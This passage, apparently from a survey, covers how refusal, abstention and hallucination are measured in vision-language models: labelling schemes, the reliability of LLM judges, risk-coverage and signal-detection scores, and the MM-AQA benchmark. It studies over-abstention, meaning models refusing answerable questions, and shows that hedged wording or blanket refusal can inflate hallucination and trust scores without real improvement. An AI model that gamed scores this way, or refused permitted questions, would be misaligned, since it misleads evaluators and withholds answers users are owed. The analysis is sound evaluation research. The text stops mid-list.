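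Distinguishing the reasons for refusal reveals changes that a simple split between answers and refusals would miss. When Suresh and colleagues moved an instruction from before the question to after it, between 13.7% and 23.6% of responses switched between answering and refusing, depending on the model and instruction. Between 20.9% and 32.1% changed label when all four labels were used. Some of the additional changes may reflect inconsistent labelling by the judge, since evidence-based and generic refusals can be hard to tell apart.

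The four rules treat the aspirin reply as follows.

| Rule | Label for the aspirin reply |
|---|---|
| Phrase list (Madhusudhan and colleagues) | Abstention if the list includes "cannot be sure" or part of it, otherwise an answer |
| Judges voting on abstention (Pramono and colleagues) | Answer if the judges look for commitment, abstention if they look for doubt |
| Explicit and implicit refusal (Zhu and colleagues) | Probably an implicit refusal |
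| Four labels and a flag (Suresh and colleagues) | Attempted answer, flagged as mixed if "I cannot be sure" counts as refusal language |

Suppose a model responds to 1,000 answerable questions with 800 plain answers, 150 replies like the aspirin one and 50 flat refusals. Its false-abstention rate is 5% if the aspirin-style replies count as answers and 20% if they count as refusals. On unanswerable questions, counting such replies as refusals raises abstention recall, so training that taught a model only to add "I cannot be sure, but" to its answers would appear to improve its recognition of missing evidence. Refusal rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule.

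A single benchmark can also treat hedged guesses in more than one way. In KoNA, Kim and colleagues accept a guess about something an image can't confirm, such as how two people are related, if the response clearly presents it as plausible rather than established. For a detail hidden by blur or poor lighting, they expect the response to state that the detail isn't visible instead of inferring it. The aspirin reply would probably fail that standard, even though it mentions the blur.

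### Mixed responses

A mixed response is hard to label because it is partly an answer and partly a refusal. Suresh and colleagues define an attempted answer broadly enough to include mixed responses, but their judge, Qwen3.5, often labelled them as refusals. One test used InternVL3-2B, fine-tuned on example responses and instructed to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. The judge flagged 277 of its 900 responses as mixed but labelled only three as attempted answers, so it must have labelled at least 274 of the mixed responses as refusals.

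With mixed responses counted as refusals, the published refusal rate under that instruction rose from 40.9% before fine-tuning to 99.7% after it, an increase of 59 percentage points. If every mixed response counted as an answer, the rate after fine-tuning would be about 69% and the increase only about 29 points. When Suresh and colleagues excluded every question that had received a mixed response, the increase was 62 points, so mixed responses did not create the whole effect. But this check can't show how much the increase depends on the label, because it leaves mixed responses out instead of counting them as answers. Training can make mixed responses more common, so a tester should report the refusal rate with them counted as refusals and with them counted as answers.

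A guide for labellers also needs to separate mixed responses from ordinary hedges. A workable rule is to treat denying the ability to answer ("I can't tell") as refusal language and denying certainty ("I can't be sure") as a hedge. Under this rule, the aspirin reply is a hedged answer, not a mixed response.

A refusal can include useful context. Asked why a group of elephants has gathered, a model might reply, "I can't tell why they are here, but they are standing beside water." The second half describes the scene without giving a reason, so this is a plain refusal. If the reply continued "so they have come to drink", it would be mixed. Zhu and colleagues score helpfulness separately from refusal, so a model can get credit for the context without the judge treating it as an answer.

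### Replies that don't fit the usual labels

"Cannot determine" is usually a refusal, but not always. If the question is "Can you tell from this photograph whether the shop is open?", "No, it's impossible to determine" is a direct answer, though it may be wrong if an "open" sign is visible in the window.

"None of the above" means that the listed options are wrong, not that the image lacks evidence. It is correct when the right option is missing and normally wrong when the right option is present. If the prompt tells the model to choose it when unsure, the tester can't tell whether the response is a rejection of the options or an abstention. Offering "none of the above" and "cannot determine" as separate options avoids this problem.

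A response that corrects a false premise also needs its own label. One MoHoBench question refers to a heavy blizzard in a scene that has none. "There is no snow in this image" is a good response, but it contains no obvious refusal phrase, so phrase matching would probably count it as an attempt to answer an unanswerable question. Suresh and colleagues would count it as an evidence-based refusal if it withheld an answer because of the false premise. On an answerable question, a correction can be a hallucination, such as a claim that the fire hydrant has no cap, and then it should not count as caution.

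Compound questions, like the one about the spice jar, need a label for each part. Kim and colleagues expect a model to withhold or correct only the invalid part and answer the rest. In one of their examples, the question is what large object is lying in front of "the four elephants", but the number of elephants is wrong. A good response corrects the number and names the object. If the whole response gets a single label, one that declines one part and answers another could be labelled mixed, although it doesn't contradict itself.

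Scoring each compound question as a single pass or fail also loses information, because a response fails whether the model accepts the false premise or gets the answerable part wrong. GPT-5 passed 63% of KoNA's single questions with false premises but only 14% of the compound ones, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which errors it made. Kim and colleagues therefore also score the factual accuracy of the answerable part. To test for over-abstention, it would help to record whether the model left that part unanswered or answered it incorrectly.

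### A labelling procedure

The labels below adapt those of Suresh and colleagues by giving corrections their own category and adding a flag for hedges. The examples are invented replies to "Which pills are in this bottle?"

| Label or flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | "They are aspirin." |
| Correction | "The bottle is empty." |
| Evidence-based refusal | "The label is too blurred to read." |
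| Safety refusal | "I can't identify medicines, because a mistake could be dangerous." |
| Generic refusal | "I'm unable to answer that." |
| Hedge flag | "They look like aspirin." |
| Mixed flag | "I can't tell what they are, but they are aspirin." |

A tester could apply them in five steps:

1. Write a guide that defines each label, gives examples on both sides of every difficult boundary, and says how to treat options and compound questions. Settle it before looking at the results.
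2. In a first pass, have an LLM judge label what each response does. Hide which version of the model produced it and whether the question is answerable, so that neither influences the label.
3. In a second pass, check the content against the answer key. Include the answers inside hedged and mixed responses.
4. Have two people independently label a random sample from each version of the model, using the same guide. Add extra hedged, mixed and refusing responses, which are the likeliest to cause disagreement, and report these separately from the random sample.
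5. Publish the guide, the judge's instructions, the agreement figures for each label, and the refusal rates with mixed responses counted both ways.

The second pass keeps the form of a response separate from its accuracy. Pramono and colleagues also separate the two, with one vote on whether a response abstains and another on whether it is correct. Their judges compare the text with the known outcome of the simulation, so a judge's misreading of the video can't affect the score.

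### Checking the judge against people

Kim and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-mini, with people on 640 model outputs. The judge and the people agreed on 94.8% of decisions overall. Agreement was 94.0% on whether a model had refused or corrected appropriately, 93.8% on whether it had handled a compound question properly, and 97.0% on factual accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report 91.43% agreement in a check covering questions about 105 images.

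These figures support using LLM judges, but they don't rule out errors that favour one version of a model. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to score responses while training their own models, so those models could have learned wording that GPT-5-mini accepts more readily than people do. Judges may also be biased towards hedged wording. A second judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 95.2% of decisions, but two language models can share a bias. The sample judged by people should therefore include outputs from the trained model.

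Human labellers also disagree with each other, so the rate at which they agree is a useful benchmark for the judge's agreement with them. When Pramono and colleagues sorted fabricated answers into types, the judges' labels matched human labels 93.1% of the time, and human labellers matched each other 93.8% of the time.

A judge with high overall agreement can still badly misestimate the refusal rate when refusals are rare, as they often are on answerable questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to such questions, 30 of which are refusals. The judge finds 28 of them but mislabels 40 of the 970 answers as refusals. It labels 95.8% of responses correctly, but its labels give a false-abstention rate of 6.8% when the true rate is 3%.

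Cohen's kappa makes this weakness easier to see by adjusting for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same overall refusal rate but assigned labels at random. In the example, $p_o$ is 0.958 and $p_e$ is about 0.906, so $\kappa$ is only about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Pramono and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for three or more labellers, of at least 0.84 among their judges, but this doesn't measure how well the judges agree with people.

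If the human sample is large enough, the tester can also correct the reported rate:

$$r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

where $r$ is the estimated true refusal rate, $q$ is the rate the judge reports, $s$ is the share of real refusals that it recognizes, and $f$ is the share of real answers that it mislabels as refusals. In the example, $s$ is 28/30 and $f$ is 40/970, which brings the 6.8% back to 3%. The tester should estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for the model before and after training. If training makes the model hedge more, the judge may mislabel more of its answers as refusals, and the refusal rate would appear to rise even if the model answered just as many questions as before.

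## Scoring caution separately from accuracy

Several common scores calculated from the labeled responses improve when a model simply abstains more often. The invented example below shows how the scores differ. A developer tests a model on 200 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, trains it against hallucination, and tests it on the same questions again.

| Response | Symbol | Before | After |
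|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to an answerable question | $R$ | 140 | 120 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | $W$ | 50 | 20 |
| Abstention on an answerable question | $F$ | 10 | 60 |
| Abstention on an unanswerable question | $J$ | 40 | 130 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | $G$ | 160 | 70 |

### Accuracy and abstention rates

The simplest measures are shares of these counts, with $N$ standing for all 400 questions.

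| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over answerable questions | $R/(R+W+F)$ | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy over all questions | $(R+J)/N$ | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| Attempted accuracy on answerable questions | $R/(R+W)$ | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| False-abstention rate | $F/(R+W+F)$ | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Abstention recall | $J/(J+G)$ | 20.0% | 65.0% |
| Answer rate | $(R+W+G)/N$ | 87.5% | 52.5% |

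Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention on an unanswerable question as correct, so it depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the test. Accuracy rises by 17.5 points here because half the questions are unanswerable. If fewer than about 18% were unanswerable, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy.

Attempted accuracy ignores abstentions, so a model can raise it by withholding the answers it is most likely to get wrong. The trained model gave 20 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, it replaced those 50 answers with abstentions. That is better than withholding 50 answers at random, which would have removed about 37 right answers and 13 wrong ones. But on this assumption, the model did not learn to correctly answer any question it had previously got wrong.

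The false-abstention rate doesn't distinguish abstentions that replaced right answers from those that replaced wrong ones. It rose by 25 points, but only 20 of the 50 new abstentions replaced right answers, so over-abstention in the strict sense rose by about 10 points.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with text-only questions. One of its tests has 5,000 short factual questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia pages. The tested models had probably seen these pages in training, so ideally they would answer every question. The table shows four of the 13 models.

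| Model | Questions refused | Wrong when it answered | Right over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate of the 13 models when it answered, but it refused more than half the questions. GPT-4o had a higher error rate but got far more questions right. Llama would rank first by error rate alone, so Bang and colleagues also report how often each model refuses and how often it answers correctly.

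### Scoring questions in pairs

The paired score of Miyai and colleagues, described earlier, is

$$\text{dual accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with a right answer and a justified abstention}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This score depends on which successes fall in the same pair, so it can't be calculated from the totals in the example. It could be from 0% to 20% before training and from 25% to 60% afterwards. If success on one half of a pair were unrelated to success on the other, the scores would be 14% and 39%.

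*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores pairs in the same way for language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A policy that chooses at random whether to act cannot exceed 25% on this benchmark. That makes the measure hard to game, but a low score can have different causes. A model that can't read small print will fail many pairs however well it judges when to abstain.

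*CLIP-UP* (2025), which describes a method for detecting unanswerable questions, treats a model's original accuracy on ordinary questions as a ceiling for its dual accuracy. The method brought the VLM Ovis2-16B to a dual accuracy of 80.59%, against a ceiling of 88.38%. *Dr. No* (2026), which describes a method that makes VLMs abstain more, reports the two separate accuracies as well as dual accuracy.

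### Risk and coverage

Research on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, calls the answer rate coverage. Risk is the error rate among the answers that remain. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied both to questions about images. In the symbols of the example,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{R+W+G}{N} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{W+G}{R+W+G}$$

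Training lowers coverage from 87.5% to 52.5% and risk from 60.0% to 42.9%. Risk is high in both cases because every answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error.

These figures give only one point for each version of the model. If the model also supplies a confidence score for each answer, the tester can withhold progressively more of the least confident answers and plot risk against coverage. If the original model's curve also shows a risk of about 43% at 52.5% coverage, training achieved no more than a confidence threshold could have.

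*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a model on 300 questions about videos. Raising the required confidence from 0 to 0.71 cut coverage from 98.7% to 63.7% and risk from 23.6% to 9.4%. By these figures, the model withheld 105 more answers, about half of them right.

A curve also depends on the questions. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested BLIP, an earlier VLM, on questions like those in its training data. It was almost perfectly accurate once they discarded its least confident 40% of answers. On questions that needed outside knowledge, and on questions people wrote to fool such models, about 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong after they discarded the least confident half.

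Testers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better, or by the highest coverage at a chosen risk. Whitehead and colleagues found that models with over 70% accuracy could answer less than 7.5% of questions at a 1% risk when they used their own probabilities to decide when to abstain. A separate component that predicted whether each answer was right raised one model's coverage at that risk from 6.8% to 15.6%.

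Neither summary shows whether the questions the model declined to answer were answerable. The curve also describes how well a model's confidence ranks its answers, and a model that ranks them very well may still abstain far too often in ordinary use.

### Putting a price on errors

Whitehead and colleagues also proposed a single score, effective reliability, in which the tester sets the cost of an error. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. (They write the cost as $c$, a letter that signal detection uses for something else.) When every answer is simply right or wrong, the average is

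$$\Phi_k = \frac{R - k\,(W+G)}{N}$$

Effective reliability can give partial credit to an answer that only a few human annotators gave. A model that abstains exactly when it would be wrong has an effective reliability equal to its ordinary accuracy, which is the highest score it can get. The model's confidence threshold is chosen on separate validation data. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) recommends effective reliability especially for unfamiliar questions, because a threshold that gives a certain risk on familiar questions may not give the same risk on new ones.

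With $k=1$, the example's score rises from −0.175 to 0.075, and with $k=10$ it rises from −4.9 to −1.95. The trained model scores higher than the original whenever $k$ is above one sixth, but on the answerable questions alone it does so only when $k$ is above two thirds. The original model would be better for someone who asks mostly answerable questions and considers an error a minor nuisance.

The trust score of Wang and colleagues uses the values +1, 0 and −1 described earlier, and they write its average as

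$$s_{\text{trust}} = 2\cdot\text{Acc} + \text{RefR} - 1$$

where Acc is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and RefR is the share that it refuses. The share of wrong answers is $1-\text{Acc}-\text{RefR}$, and subtracting that from Acc gives the formula. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is the same as $\Phi_1$. In the example, Acc falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and RefR rises from 0.125 to 0.475, which again gives −0.175 and 0.075.

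A model that refuses everything has an Acc of 0 and a RefR of 1, so its trust score is $0+1-1=0$. A model that always answers and is right with probability $p$ scores $2p-1$, so the model that refuses everything scores higher whenever $p$ is below one half. It also scores higher than the original model in the example, even though that model gave 140 right answers. If half the questions on a test are unanswerable, a model that always answers can't score above 0, even if it gets every answerable question right.

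The HalluLens figures show the effect in real models. Llama-3.1-405B would get a trust score of 0.20 and GPT-4o 0.09, although GPT-4o answered far more questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B would both score about 0, even though the larger model got more than four times as many questions right.

The trust score also rests on the assumption that users prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and, in most conditions, refusals from a text-based AI system. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers but more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Satisfaction is a poor measure of harm, since people may be satisfied with a false answer until they act on it. Still, the result suggests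 that testers should choose the penalty for an error for a particular use and report results for more than one penalty. The same penalty can help set the confidence threshold below which a deployed model abstains.

### Correlation between abstaining and unanswerability

Some measures ignore whether the answers are right and look only at whether the model abstains on the appropriate questions. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between two yes/no facts about each question, namely whether it is unanswerable and whether the model abstained:

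$$\text{MCC} = \frac{J(R+W) - FG}{\sqrt{(J+F)(J+G)(R+W+F)(R+W+G)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the model abstains on exactly the unanswerable questions and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to answerability. Before training, the numerator is $40\times190-10\times160=6{,}000$ and the coefficient is 0.23. After training, the coefficient is 0.35.

A model that abstains indiscriminately is less likely to get a high MCC than a high F1 score for abstention, which He and Chen report among their measures for VAD-R. F1 combines abstention recall with precision, the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, and equals $2J/(2J+F+G)$. In the example, F1 more than doubles, from 0.32 to 0.67, but a model that abstained on all 400 questions would also score 0.67. MCC is undefined for such a model because one factor in the denominator is zero, and testers usually record it as 0.

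An MCC of 0.35 is a clear improvement on 0.23, but the coefficient doesn't show whether the model became better at recognizing unanswerable questions or just more likely to abstain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, can separate the two.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a model abstains when its evidence that a question is unanswerable exceeds a threshold. Unanswerable questions give more of this evidence on average, but some answerable questions give just as much. The model can abstain on more unanswerable questions either because it separates the two kinds better or because its threshold is lower. Only lowering the threshold necessarily makes it abstain on more answerable questions too.

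Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of question, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If $h$ is abstention recall and $f$ is the false-abstention rate, then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(h)+z(f)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.2)\approx-0.84$. The model is biased against abstaining when $c$ is positive and toward abstaining when $c$ is negative.

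| | $z(h)$ | $z(f)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.84 | −1.64 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| After | 0.39 | −0.52 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Sensitivity barely changes, while the criterion falls by more than one unit. If training had left $d'$ at 0.80 and only lowered the threshold until the false-abstention rate reached 30%, abstention recall would have risen from 20% to 61%. It actually rose to 65%, so the lower threshold accounts for about 41 of the 45 points. With the same change in threshold and no gain in sensitivity, MCC would have risen from 0.23 to 0.31.

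Even the small gain in $d'$ may be due to chance. If we treat the two test runs as independent, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.22. The change in $c$, by contrast, is about ten times its standard error.

Real models differ in the same way. On the AgentAbstain tasks that called for abstention, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly abstained on 79.0% and GPT-5.5 on 61.2%. The gap comes from the criterion, which is 0.01 for Claude and 0.47 for GPT-5.5, rather than from judgement. Liu and colleagues calculate almost equal sensitivities for the two models, 1.73 for Claude and 1.78 for GPT-5.5.

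Training can also shift the criterion alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied language models deciding whether an action was warranted. They altered each model's internal activations to make it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered version. This moved the criterion in four models without a significant change in sensitivity. Prompts often have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on harmful and harmless requests. Their prompts changed how readily the models refused much more than how well the models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

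The same calculation can show a real gain in a VLM. *CAST* (2026) reduces hallucination by changing how an already trained model attends to the image, and it reports full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 of POPE's yes/no questions. With the change, the model correctly answered "no" for 92.0% of absent objects, up from 81.7%, but it also wrongly answered "no" for 14.9% of present objects, up from 9.3%. If "no" is treated as the cautious response, the criterion fell from 0.21 to −0.18, meaning the model became readier to say "no", and sensitivity rose from 2.23 to 2.45, meaning it also became somewhat better at telling present objects from absent ones.

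### The assumptions behind d′

The formulas assume that the evidence varies along a single scale and follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of question, and that the model applies one threshold throughout. The tester can't check these assumptions with a single pair of rates for each model. Confidence ratings make a check possible because each rating can serve as a separate threshold.

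The ratings that Madhusudhan and colleagues collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow such a check. Counting ratings of 1 or 2 as abstentions gives a $d'$ of about 0.86, counting ratings up to 3 gives 0.80, and counting ratings up to 4 gives 0.65. The responses were the same each time, so the model's ability to recognize unanswerable questions can't have changed. Chance may explain some of the drop, since the lowest of these thresholds produced only eight false abstentions, but unequal spreads would also produce a drop.

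*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the usual remedy. The tester plots $z(h)$ against $z(f)$ for several thresholds and measures the slope, $s$, of the line through the points. A slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. An adjusted measure of sensitivity allows for this:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[z(h) - s\,z(f)]$$

For Claude's ratings, $s$ is about 0.86 and $d_a$ stays between 0.63 and 0.64 at all three thresholds. If the invented model had the same slope, its adjusted sensitivity would rise from 0.61 to 0.90, a larger gain than the equal-spread formula gives. Willingness to abstain would then account for about 35 of the 45 points of extra recall instead of 41, which is still most of the change. A tester who reports only $d'$ could therefore overlook part of a real improvement.

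Another option is the area under the curve that plots abstention recall against the false-abstention rate. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't assume any particular distribution, but it too needs several thresholds.

If a model never abstains on one kind of question, $z(0)$ is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this with a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of abstentions and 1 to the number of questions. Because $c$ is relative to the midpoint between the two kinds of question, it also depends on how hard those questions are. So, as Dong and colleagues point out, criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions avoids this problem.

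Finally, $d'$ does not depend on whether the answers are right. In the example, if the original model's other answers stayed the same, the new abstentions replaced 60% of its wrong answers to answerable questions but only 14% of its right ones. This selectivity is useful, and it affects attempted accuracy and the risk–coverage curve but not $d'$.

### The trade-off in MM-AQA

The MM-AQA benchmark of Madhusudhan and colleagues shows how these measures behave with recent models. Its 2,079 items consist of 553 university-level science, medicine and engineering questions with images, taken from the MMMU benchmark, and 1,526 questions about long documents.

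The researchers used 22 kinds of alteration to make the unanswerable items. They covered parts of images with black rectangles, hid pages of documents, rewrote questions to ask about things that weren't there, and added captions that contradicted the documents. Two VLMs then judged each altered item, and people reviewed the items on which the models disagreed. Human annotators checked a sample of the items that passed and confirmed 98% as unanswerable. The checking models came from the same families as the models under test, so the selection may have favoured items that models in those families can more easily recognize as unanswerable.

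Each model gave a brief answer, an answer with a confidence rating, and an answer after step-by-step reasoning. The standard prompt didn't mention abstaining. A stricter prompt told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure and claimed that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes.

The researchers also built multi-agent systems, in which one copy of a model proposed an answer and another copy, the verifier, either approved it or replaced it with "I Don't Know". In some versions, the verifier could instead request a revision, for up to three rounds.

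The paper's main scores are answerable accuracy, $R/(R+W+F)$, and unanswerable accuracy, which is the same as abstention recall. The text defines a false negative as an abstention on an unanswerable question, but the formula for answerable accuracy includes false negatives among the answerable questions. The formula is the one to follow, because counting false negatives as abstentions on answerable questions reproduces the published MCC of 0.068 for Claude's highest confidence threshold.

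That MCC also differs from the standard formula. It counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as the same kind of error as answering an unanswerable one, so it mixes perception with abstention. The invented model would score 0.14 before training and 0.26 after, compared with 0.23 and 0.35 on the standard formula. The choice of formula can also reverse a conclusion. As Claude's confidence threshold rises from 1 to 4, the paper's coefficient falls from 0.113 to 0.068, while the standard coefficient rises from 0.18 to 0.25.

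The table gives results for the MMMU part, where the models answered briefly and the verifier made a single pass under the standard prompt. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Answerable accuracy | Unanswerable accuracy | False-abstention rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.7% | 1.2% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude, stricter prompt | 59.7% | 41.7% | 5% | 1.47 | 0.94 |
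| Claude with verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.48 |
| GPT-5 alone | 68.3% | 4.9% | 1% | – | – |
| GPT-5, stricter prompt | 61.8% | 37.2% | 11% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 with verifier | 53.6% | 61.7% | 22% | 1.07 | 0.24 |

On their own, the models abstained too rarely to estimate sensitivity ($d'$) reliably. Claude abstained on three unanswerable questions and no answerable ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.73 after the log-linear correction, but a few more abstentions on either kind of question would change that figure greatly.

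With the verifier, Claude abstained on nearly 83% of the unanswerable questions but also on half of the answerable ones. Its sensitivity was lower than with the stricter prompt, so it caught more unanswerable questions because it was much more willing to abstain. The same was true on the document questions, where Claude's false-abstention rate was about 42% with the verifier and 9% with the stricter prompt. For GPT-5 on the MMMU part, sensitivity was similar with both approaches, and the verifier again mainly made the model more willing to abstain.

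The verifier's instructions partly explain this. They tell it to look for flaws and to treat a wrong approval as worse than an abstention. In a single pass, they also require it to abstain when it thinks the proposed answer is wrong, even if the evidence is sufficient, so some of its false abstentions are wrong answers that it caught. Adding the verifier to Claude reduced wrong answers to answerable questions by about 83 and right ones by about 67, and raised attempted accuracy from 60.7% to about 76%. Claude's best MCC, by the paper's formula, was 0.287 with a single pass but 0.224 when the two copies could exchange up to three rounds of comments.

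None of the systems exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable accuracy. One of the closest on the MMMU part used no verifier, only a prompt that told Claude to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. Claude scored 64.3% on answerable questions and 62.8% on unanswerable ones. Its abstention recall rose greatly, with no loss of answerable accuracy. On documents, however, the prompt reduced answerable accuracy to 46.4%, from 67.3% under the standard prompt.

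Average abstention recall also hides large differences between kinds of unanswerable question. With the stricter prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 78.5% of the MMMU questions that the researchers rewrote to ask for unavailable information, but on only 26.2% of those where they masked or cropped out the necessary visual information. A model that learned to spot badly formed questions could therefore raise its average recall without getting better at noticing missing visual evidence.

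## Detecting hedged wording that raises hallucination scores

A model can become more cautious without refusing anything. Suppose training teaches it to write "There may be a dog" where it used to write "There is a dog". If the tester's labels count hedged answers as answers, the false-abstention rate, abstention recall and $d'$ all stay the same, but some hallucination scores improve because the scoring method leaves out the hedged claim or scores it leniently.

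### How claim-level checking works

Claim-level checking splits a response into small factual statements and compares each one with the image. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, built a measure of this kind that works in three steps:

1. ChatGPT labels each clause of the response as descriptive or analytical. A descriptive clause states what the image shows, and an analytical one interprets it or adds general knowledge. Only descriptive clauses go on to the next step.
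2. ChatGPT breaks the descriptive clauses into "atomic facts", each about a single object, relation, colour, count or other attribute. For example, "a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it" becomes five facts, including "There is a cat" and "There is a red couch".
3. A VLM looks at the image and answers yes or no to whether each fact is right. The score is the share of facts that get a yes.

Suppose a photograph shows a frisbee on grass and no dog. A model writes, "There is a frisbee on the grass. There is a dog." The first sentence makes three correct claims: there is a frisbee, there is grass, and the frisbee is on the grass. The second makes one false claim, so three of the four claims are correct and the score is 75%. If the model writes "There may be a dog" instead, the score depends on how the checker handles the hedge.

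| Treatment of "There may be a dog" | Facts supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The checker labels it as opinion or analysis and drops it | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| The checker extracts only definite claims, so it leaves this one out | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| The checker keeps the hedge, then accepts the claim because a dog is possible | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| The checker rewrites it as "There is a dog" and rejects it | 3 of 4 | 75% |

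In FaithScore, hedged claims are most likely to go unchecked because of the labelling step. Jing and colleagues give the example "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan." They label the swan clause analytical, so FaithScore doesn't check it, although anyone who knows birds could tell from the picture whether it is a swan. The instructions to ChatGPT include a similar case about people beside a tennis court, where "They appear to be onlookers" is labelled analytical. Every clause with "appear", "might" or "possibly" in the instructions' worked examples has this label, so ChatGPT could learn to treat the hedge itself as a sign of analysis.

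A visual check should exclude some of these clauses. For example, a photograph of a camera operator at a tennis court can't show whether the footage is for a competition. But the same label also covers claims that could be checked against the image.

A hedge that survives the labelling step probably has little effect, because ChatGPT's examples for the second step turn everything into plain statements such as "There is a horse". The verifier would then receive "There is a dog", without the hedge, and reject it.

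Jing and colleagues found that FaithScore agreed with human ratings of faithfulness much better than CHAIR did, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.17. This doesn't show that FaithScore handles hedges well, because the human annotators, like FaithScore, skipped analytical clauses, which made up nearly half of the clauses in the annotated responses. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well by stating fewer facts, and suggest reporting response length alongside the score. Length would not reveal hedging, though, since "there may be a dog" is longer than "there is a dog".

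### How other measures treat a hedge

CHAIR counts only object words. Rohrbach and colleagues split a caption into words, make each one singular, and use a list of synonyms to match them to 80 kinds of object, so "may be" has no effect on the score. In the frisbee example, the response mentions two listed objects, a frisbee and a dog, and one of them is wrong, so the CHAIR score is 50% with or without the hedge.

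AMBER treats descriptions in much the same way. Wang and colleagues use language software to extract the nouns, then keep those that appear in the benchmark's list of annotated objects. A hedged object counts as a full mention, so it raises the hallucination score if it is absent from the image and object coverage if it is present. Neither method has a step for negation, so even "I can't see a dog" would count as mentioning a dog.

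Hedging therefore can't improve a model's CHAIR score, but leaving the dog out or writing "something" instead can. The link that Fazli and colleagues found between fewer hallucinations and lower coverage must come from omitted objects, because hedging an object would not have changed either figure. These measures match words, so they also don't reward a well-placed hedge or check claims about colour, number or position.

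MMHal-Bench has an LLM judge rate each response from 0 to 6. Sun and colleagues' instructions for the judge include an example response that correctly places a photograph at an airport but says that the image doesn't reveal which one, although a sign in the photograph reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The instructions say that this is not a hallucination and that it is fine for a model to express uncertainty. None of the five examples in the instructions contains a hedged false claim, so the score for "There may be a dog" when there is no dog depends on the judge.

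The rating scale also favours uninformative responses. An uninformative response with no hallucination gets 3, while a very informative response that contains one gets at most 2. The best of the 11 models in the original results averaged 2.53, so a model that answered every question vaguely but without hallucinating would have outscored all of them if the judge had followed the scale strictly.

| Measure | "There may be a dog", no dog in the image | "There may be a dog", dog in the image |
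|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Wrong object | Correct object |
| AMBER, descriptions | Wrong object | Correct object, and raises coverage |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | Unclear, since the scoring looks only for "yes" or "no" | Unclear, for the same reason |
| MMHal-Bench | Up to the judge, whose instructions tolerate uncertainty | No hallucination, but possibly less informative |
| FaithScore | Unscored if labelled analytical, wrong if rewritten as a plain fact | Unscored or correct |

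### Restyled responses get higher scores

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether wording alone can raise a judge's score. They took the 96 responses that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave on MMHal-Bench and restyled them with fixed rules that added no new claims about the image:

- Eight rules turned plain statements into hedged ones. For example, "there is" became "there appears to be".
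- Each response began with "Based on the visual information in the image", unless it already had a similar opening.
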